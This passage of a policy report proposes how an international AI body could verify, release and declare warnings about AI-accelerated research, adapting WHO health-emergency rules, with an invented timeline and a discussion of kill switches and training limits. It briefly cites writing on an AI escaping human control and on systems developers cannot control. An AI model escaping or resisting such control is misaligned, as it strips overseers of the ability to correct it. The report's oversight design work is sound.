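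Evaluators could also check a developer's account against records of its computing use. If the developer rents chips, the cloud company holds usage and billing records. These would help evaluators judge whether extra computing power explained a jump in progress, but not how much AI had contributed, since an AI agent may use as much computing power repeating a failed experiment as doing useful research. Records from a developer that owned its data centres would be less independent, because the developer would keep them itself.

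## Release and declaration rules for an international AI body

Once a holding body had verified a report of AI acceleration, it would have to decide, as the WHO does, when to tell other governments and whether to raise a public alarm. Several writers want an international system for AI emergencies, and some cite the International Health Regulations (IHR) as a model. They are mostly thinking of sudden disasters, so the release and declaration rules for acceleration below are this report's own.

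### Published proposals for an AI emergency system

*Taking control* (2023), a set of policies against extinction risks from AI, made an early call for governments to develop the ability to identify an imminent AI emergency and respond quickly, and to test it with regular drills. The United States and the United Kingdom would build their own systems first, and other countries would join later through a treaty. The Progressive (2026) points out that the main US state laws on advanced AI, in California and New York, still cover ongoing oversight but not crisis response.

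In a 2025 TIME article, *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency*, Jon Truby cites the WHO's power to declare a global health emergency as one model for AI. He defines an AI emergency as an extraordinary event, caused by the development, use or malfunction of AI, that risks severe harm across borders and is too much for any one country to handle. Governments could act even if they only suspected AI was involved.

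The definition includes AI development, so a dangerous acceleration of it could qualify. But this definition is harder to meet than the one for a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), which requires only that an event may need a coordinated response. Nobody could easily show in advance that faster research at one company was more than any country could handle.

Truby wants governments to agree on triggers and a severity scale, but doesn't specify either. He suggests a named global co-ordinator within the United Nations who could quickly bring together technical experts, police and disaster specialists. He doesn't say whether this person could declare an emergency over the objection of the country where it began, as Article 12 of the IHR allows the WHO's Director-General to do.

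The Centre for International Law's *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose* summarises his second TIME article, about an AI that escapes human control. In it, he calls for agreed warning signs, triggers and shutdown measures, and a single authorised channel of communication. A sharp rise in the pace of AI research would be an obvious candidate for a warning sign.

Woods (2026), in *Living Without an AI Kill Switch*, instead values the IHR as a way for countries to share information about an outbreak "without fear of ostracism or reprisal". That is a fair account of their purpose, but not of what happened to South Africa after it reported Omicron. She wants the G20 to set up expert groups that meet regularly and write rules for sharing information about AI-driven cyberattacks and biological threats. Companies and researchers, as well as governments, could report. Woods does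 not propose a definition of an emergency or say who would declare one.

The fullest treatment is *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), from the London institute Chatham House. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues think that governments may agree on binding rules only after an AI crisis, and that governments should therefore draft the agreements now. The drafts would include "red lines", the levels or types of AI risk that states consider unacceptable. If anyone crossed one, international bodies could activate protocols they had prepared in advance.

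Chatham House also wants national emergency powers that take effect automatically under pre-defined conditions. A government could then demand data quickly or temporarily restrict an AI system's operation, subject to scrutiny by courts and the public. Automatic triggers would prevent officials from putting off a decision, as the WHO did over Ebola in 2014. They suit acceleration less well, because estimates like METR's are so uncertain that measurement error alone might set off a trigger or stop it from going off. The Chatham House paper does not name an international official to raise the alarm.

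Other proposals mainly address who would collect the information. In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, Chesterman and Hall (2026) propose an International Artificial Intelligence Agency that would, among other tasks, run a trusted forum for information on the risks of the most advanced models. The Club of Rome's *Urgency of creating governance of Artificial General Intelligence* suggests a global observatory to track research and give early warnings. The World Internet Conference recommends the IHR as a reference for early warning and rapid intervention, but cautions against simply copying existing institutions for AI governance.

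### The release conditions translated

Under Article 11 of the IHR, the WHO may inform all governments about a notified outbreak once any of five conditions holds, none of which requires a death. By contrast, Gomez and colleagues note that California's AI law treats the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The EU's definition of a serious AI incident also mostly requires actual harm. A body that waited for harm from acceleration would warn governments too late for them to prepare.

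The table gives a possible AI version of each condition.

| IHR release condition | AI version | Does it survive translation? |
|---|---|---|
| The Director-General has declared a PHEIC. | The director of the holding body has declared an AI emergency. | Yes |
| The WHO has confirmed international spread. | Evaluators have confirmed that AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress at two or more unrelated developers. | Yes, but for a different reason |
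| Measures against spread are unlikely to succeed. | A developer's safeguards no longer keep pace with its research. | Yes |
| The affected country lacks the capacity to stop the spread. | The host government has tried and failed to obtain records or enforce a safeguard. | Only in this narrow form |
| Movement of people or goods requires immediate control measures. | Someone has stolen, or is about to publish, the weights of a model that drives the speed-up. | In part |

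**Spread.** A disease that appears in a second country has usually travelled there, but a second AI developer may have found a way to speed up development independently. Other governments should still be told, because the danger no longer depends on one company's choices and secrecy protects less of a lead. This applies even if both developers are in the same country, since two fast American laboratories would concern Brazil as much as one American and one Chinese laboratory.

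The threshold for release should be higher than the 1.5-fold speed-up proposed for notification. Otherwise, modest gains across the industry would soon end confidentiality for everyone, and developers would anticipate this when deciding what to report. "Roughly doubled" could mean a central estimate of at least 2 and a range that starts above 1.5. METR's October findings on Anthropic would not have met this condition, partly because METR had assessed only one developer.

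**Safeguards.** Evaluators could check whether the developer finishes its safety tests on one model before using the next one for research. They could do this from dates alone, without learning any research methods. This condition is the most useful of the five because it ties the speed-up to a danger and can apply to a single developer. A company could evade it by shortening its tests, so the holding body would have to specify what the tests must include.

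If the capacity condition were translated literally to AI, it would almost always hold. For instance, the United States has no federal reporting law, so the holding body could release every American notification on the day it arrived, which would make confidentiality meaningless. The narrower version applies only after a government has tried and failed to take a specific action.

The AI models that speed up a company's research can cross borders, although the speedup itself does not spread through travellers as a disease does. Once other people have a model's weights, nobody can reliably recall every copy. The movement condition should not cover models that customers use only through the developer's own servers, because the developer can still cut off access.

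The IHR's extra rule on informing the public would work badly for AI. The WHO may publish a government's confidential information only if other information about the event is already public. A body holding AI developers' confidential information could easily meet this requirement for Anthropic, which publishes figures on how much of its research AI leads, but not for a developer that published nothing. The rule would therefore protect the most secretive companies. A better rule would require the body to inform the public no later than 14 days after it informs governments. The notice would give the size of the speed-up, the uncertainty and the condition that permitted release, but no research methods.

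### Who should declare the emergency

The body could release facts without judging how alarming they are, but it would need a definition of an emergency to declare one. The PHEIC test adapts fairly easily. An AI emergency would be a speed-up that is extraordinary, creates a serious risk for other states and may require a coordinated response. A director could make that judgement, alone or with expert advisers, or member states could vote on it.

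| Who declares | Speed | Risk of capture | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director alone | Hours or days | High, because one person depends on a few governments and companies for evidence and money | Weak if a powerful state objects |
| Director advised by experts | Days, if the experts meet promptly | Lower, if the advisers are independent and publish their reasons | Stronger, because others can check the reasoning |
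| Vote of states | Weeks or months | High, because leading AI countries can offer others access to technology | Strongest in principle, but weak if the leading AI countries reject the result |

A single director could decide quickly, but the WHO's Ebola declarations of 2014 and 2026 show how much the speed depends on who holds the post. The head of an AI body would have even stronger reasons than the WHO's director-general to avoid giving offence, because a handful of developers would control nearly all the evidence.

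Expert advisers make it harder for a director to ignore the evidence, though they can cause delay, as the Ebola committee did in 2018 and 2019. Independent advisers would be hard to find in AI, since many experts work for the developers or own shares in them. The WHO had a milder version of this problem with its swine flu advisers in 2009.

The basic problem with letting states vote on whether there is an emergency is that the body would first have to release the information to all of them, because they can't judge evidence they haven't seen. Chatham House also thinks that large consensus-based forums move too slowly to respond to a crisis. Votes might also be bought, since most developing countries, according to Wilkinson and colleagues, have no advanced AI industry of their own and depend on the United States or China for the technology.

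Governments still need a role, because they may not accept the result without one. Carnegie Endowment (2024) recommends deep government involvement in periodic UN reports on AI, as in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, because it helps scientific conclusions gain political acceptance. Such reports can take several years. An article on Völkerrechtsblog likewise favours an intergovernmental AI organisation in which experts and civil society take part. Both suggestions are better suited to writing the rules in advance than to applying them in an emergency.

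The best compromise is probably a director advised by a committee of experts, with some changes to the WHO's procedure. The director could declare an emergency first and consult the committee within five days. The committee could also convene itself, which the WHO's committees can't do, so a hesitant director could not keep the experts silent. Its members would have no financial interest in AI companies, and it would publish its reasons and any disagreement among members. A declaration would expire after three months unless the director renewed it. Member states could end a declaration early by a two-thirds vote, but they could not stop the director from making one.

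### An invented case

In this case, a developer in Country A finds that it has sped up. The notification and verification deadlines are the ones proposed for AI in the previous section. The evaluators already work inside the company and use a standard method, so they need much less time than METR did.

| Day | What happens | Who learns of the speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The developer estimates that AI has raised its pace to 2.2 times the old rate. | The developer |
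| 17 | The developer has checked the figure and notified its national office, which forwards the report. | Government A and the holding body |
| 31 | The developer gives the evaluators its records. | The evaluators |
| 45 | The evaluators estimate a factor of 2.1, with a range of 1.6 to 2.7. Government A refuses to let the body inform others. | Nobody new |
| 60 | A developer in Country B reports a similar speed-up. | Government B, for its own developer |
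| 80 | The evaluators confirm the second report. The director gives both governments 48 hours to correct facts. | Nobody new |
| 82 | Government A objects that the notice will help its rivals. The director sends it anyway. | All member governments |
| 84 | The expert committee votes eight to five that there is an emergency. The director declares one. | The public |

The public warning says that AI has roughly doubled the pace of research at two developers, and gives the range of the estimates. It adds that both companies still finish their safety tests on time and that nobody has found any resulting harm. The five dissenting experts cite these two facts to explain why they did not consider the risk to other states serious enough.

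Government A's refusal delayed the warning by about five weeks. On day 45, its developer was the only one with a confirmed speed-up, so the spread condition was not yet met. If the evaluators had found that day that the developer was using new models before it had finished testing the old ones, the director could have informed other governments on day 47 instead of day 82.

The director could also have ended the confidentiality on day 45 by declaring an emergency. This option matters because a developer far ahead of everyone else might never meet the spread condition, even though its lead could be the most important thing for other governments to know. But the director would have had to act on one uncertain estimate from one company, against the wishes of that company's government.

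### What a delay costs

If something doubles at a steady rate, its growth during a delay is

growth = 2^(delay / doubling time).

The WHO declared COVID-19 an emergency eight days after its committee split on 22 January 2020. In that time, cases would grow by a factor of 2^(8/6.4), or about 2.4, with a doubling time of 6.4 days, and would quadruple with the four-day doubling time estimated from the Chinese data.

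A comparable figure for AI is a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete. If this doubles every four months, it grows by the same factor of 2.4 in about 150 days, and by a factor of about 1.6 in the 84 days of the invented case. An AI body could therefore seem to have much more time than the WHO, and could perhaps take weeks for verification.

But the four-month doubling time would shrink if AI were speeding up its own development. Suppose each doubling takes 20% less time than the one before. The first four would take 122, 97, 78 and 62 days, or about a year in total, and the fifth would take 50. Starting from that fifth doubling, growth by a factor of 2.4 would take about 60 days instead of 150, and growth during an 84-day procedure would be by a factor of about 3.6.

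The acceleration could not continue forever, because developers would run short of chips or have to wait for slow experiments. But deadlines that are reasonable when a treaty is signed could become too long within a year, so the body should review them every quarter and shorten them if the doubling time falls.

The comparison with COVID-19 shows how the two growth rates differ, but it doesn't measure how much harm a delay would do. Each COVID-19 case is a person who may infect others, while task length is a test score. When task length doubles, an AI model can do longer tasks, but it doesn't necessarily do twice the damage or make its developer's research go twice as fast. Some of the new abilities may help people. The damage could also be greater than estimated with the formula if a model crossed a threshold, for example if it could carry out a cyberattack that the previous model could not.

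### Whether a warning would spur rivals

A government that learned AI development had sped up abroad might spend heavily on its own developers and let them skip safety tests. It might also threaten force. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) advises the United States to plan for a nuclear-armed adversary that threatens military action, up to nuclear strikes, because it believes an American AI project is close to a decisive strategic advantage. An official notice from an international body could strengthen that belief.

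The notice could also help competitors technically. Even if it didn't describe the methods, they would learn that a large speed-up was possible and might invest more in finding it.

The best reply is that rivals would often learn something anyway, since Anthropic and OpenAI already publish some figures. Without a verified estimate, a foreign government might rely on company publicity or rumours from staff. A government that believed the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported would have much more reason to panic than one that believed METR's estimate of about a doubling.

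This reply is weaker when a developer really is far ahead and has kept its lead secret. The director could then brief rival governments privately, through the kind of back-channel that Chatham House recommends, before telling the public. The Asia Research Institute's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* argues that a shared perception of threat may be enough to get even strategic rivals to negotiate.

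Governments may not see a speed-up as a shared threat. Chatham House found that crises were more likely to produce lasting cooperation when they harmed all the major powers equally, as the 2008 financial crisis did. A faster developer may look like an advantage to its own government and a danger to everyone else. If safeguards are failing, however, an AI system that its developer cannot control could harm people in the developer's own country too. A warning that emphasised the state of the safeguards would therefore give rivals a better reason to cooperate than one about speed alone.

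### Whether the leading countries would join or stay

Most of the evidence is in the United States and China, and either could refuse to share it. Wilkinson and colleagues think the United States has no incentive to constrain its industry through an international agreement when it can regulate at home. They say China can't accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. Fast Company (2025) reported that the Trump administration had rejected calls for a legally binding global body to oversee AI.

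Woods would have the other G20 countries go ahead even if the United States or China refused to take part. Chesterman and Hall also want a coalition of willing states, scientific institutions and companies to start the work. They accept that both countries will be indispensable in the long run, but do not want them to delay the start. This is a good answer to the diplomatic problem, but the body would still have very little evidence if the leading developers sent it nothing.

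Members could get some of that evidence by making notification a condition of selling advanced AI in their markets. If the European Union, Japan and India did this, American companies would have a reason to comply whatever their government's position. The bigger the coalition, the more sales a company would lose by refusing. However, the United States might retaliate or order its companies not to report.

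China's objection can be partly answered, because the proposed verification rules call for test scores, training dates and the amount of computing power, but not model weights. Those records still reveal something about how a company trains its models. As a compromise, Chinese evaluators could do the calculation by a common method and let foreign evaluators check a sample. Other countries would trust the result less than a full inspection, but they would know more than they do now.

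A country could also join and then leave. The treaty could require a year's notice and continued reporting in the meantime, but no one could force a government to comply. It would probably work better to share the body's findings only with states that keep reporting. If the United States stopped, it would lose verified information about Chinese developers, and if China stopped, it would lose the same information about American ones. This would deter each country from leaving only as long as the other took part.

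### What governments could do after a warning

The lack of agreed countermeasures for AI is the hardest objection to answer. Even for Bundibugyo Ebola, which had no approved vaccine or treatment, health officials knew to find patients, isolate them and trace their contacts. There is no equally settled list of responses to an AI warning.

Most of the suggested measures apply after an AI system has gone wrong. Truby mentions slowing high-risk AI services and switching critical infrastructure to manual control. Chatham House wants developers to build in circuit breakers, which stop a model from producing certain dangerous outputs, and kill switches, which shut it down. These measures could limit the damage from a malfunction, but switching a power company to manual control would not slow research in a laboratory.

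Even the kill switch is controversial. Members of both US parties support requiring one, and Representative Ted Lieu co-introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, but the International Center for Law & Economics' *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* opposes the idea. Woods doubts that such a simple solution still exists, if it ever did.

Limiting new training runs would affect the research more directly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which countries do this after a dangerous AI system alarms them. They could slow or stop the runs, but each side would need to verify that the other was complying, and governments would have to prepare for that in advance. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) recommends that governments start tracking AI chips now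 and fund research on chips that could report their location and the type of work they were doing.

A limit on training runs might still miss much of the acceleration in AI research. If AI agents speed up research by writing code and running many small experiments, a developer could keep benefiting from them without starting a large run. Governments would also have to limit the computing power available for that work, and it would be harder to separate from ordinary business use.

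*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that a treaty could restrict AI development from its first stage, while states work out how much preparation they need before relaxing the restrictions. Treaties usually introduce binding limits later. The Vienna Convention on the ozone layer initially set none on emissions, which was tolerable because ozone depletion was slow and roughly linear, whereas AI development is fast and exponential. Starting with restrictions would save time after a warning. But governments would have to accept limits before knowing what would end them, and the same governments rejected a 48-hour deadline for accepting the WHO's help.

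The best reply to the objection is that a first set of recommendations needn't include a halt. Much of the WHO's advice during a PHEIC is about surveillance and preparation. For the three months of an AI emergency, a director could recommend that:

- developers with a confirmed speed-up report their pace every two weeks
- they finish safety tests on each new model before using it for research
- they strengthen protection against the theft of model weights
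- governments fix weaknesses in critical software and rehearse their response to a serious AI incident
- governments prepare the legal powers and inspections they would need to limit computing power, without yet imposing a limit

Governments could start on most of these recommendations without settling whether acceleration is good or bad. Developers would probably resist the one on safety tests most, because it is the most likely to slow their research.
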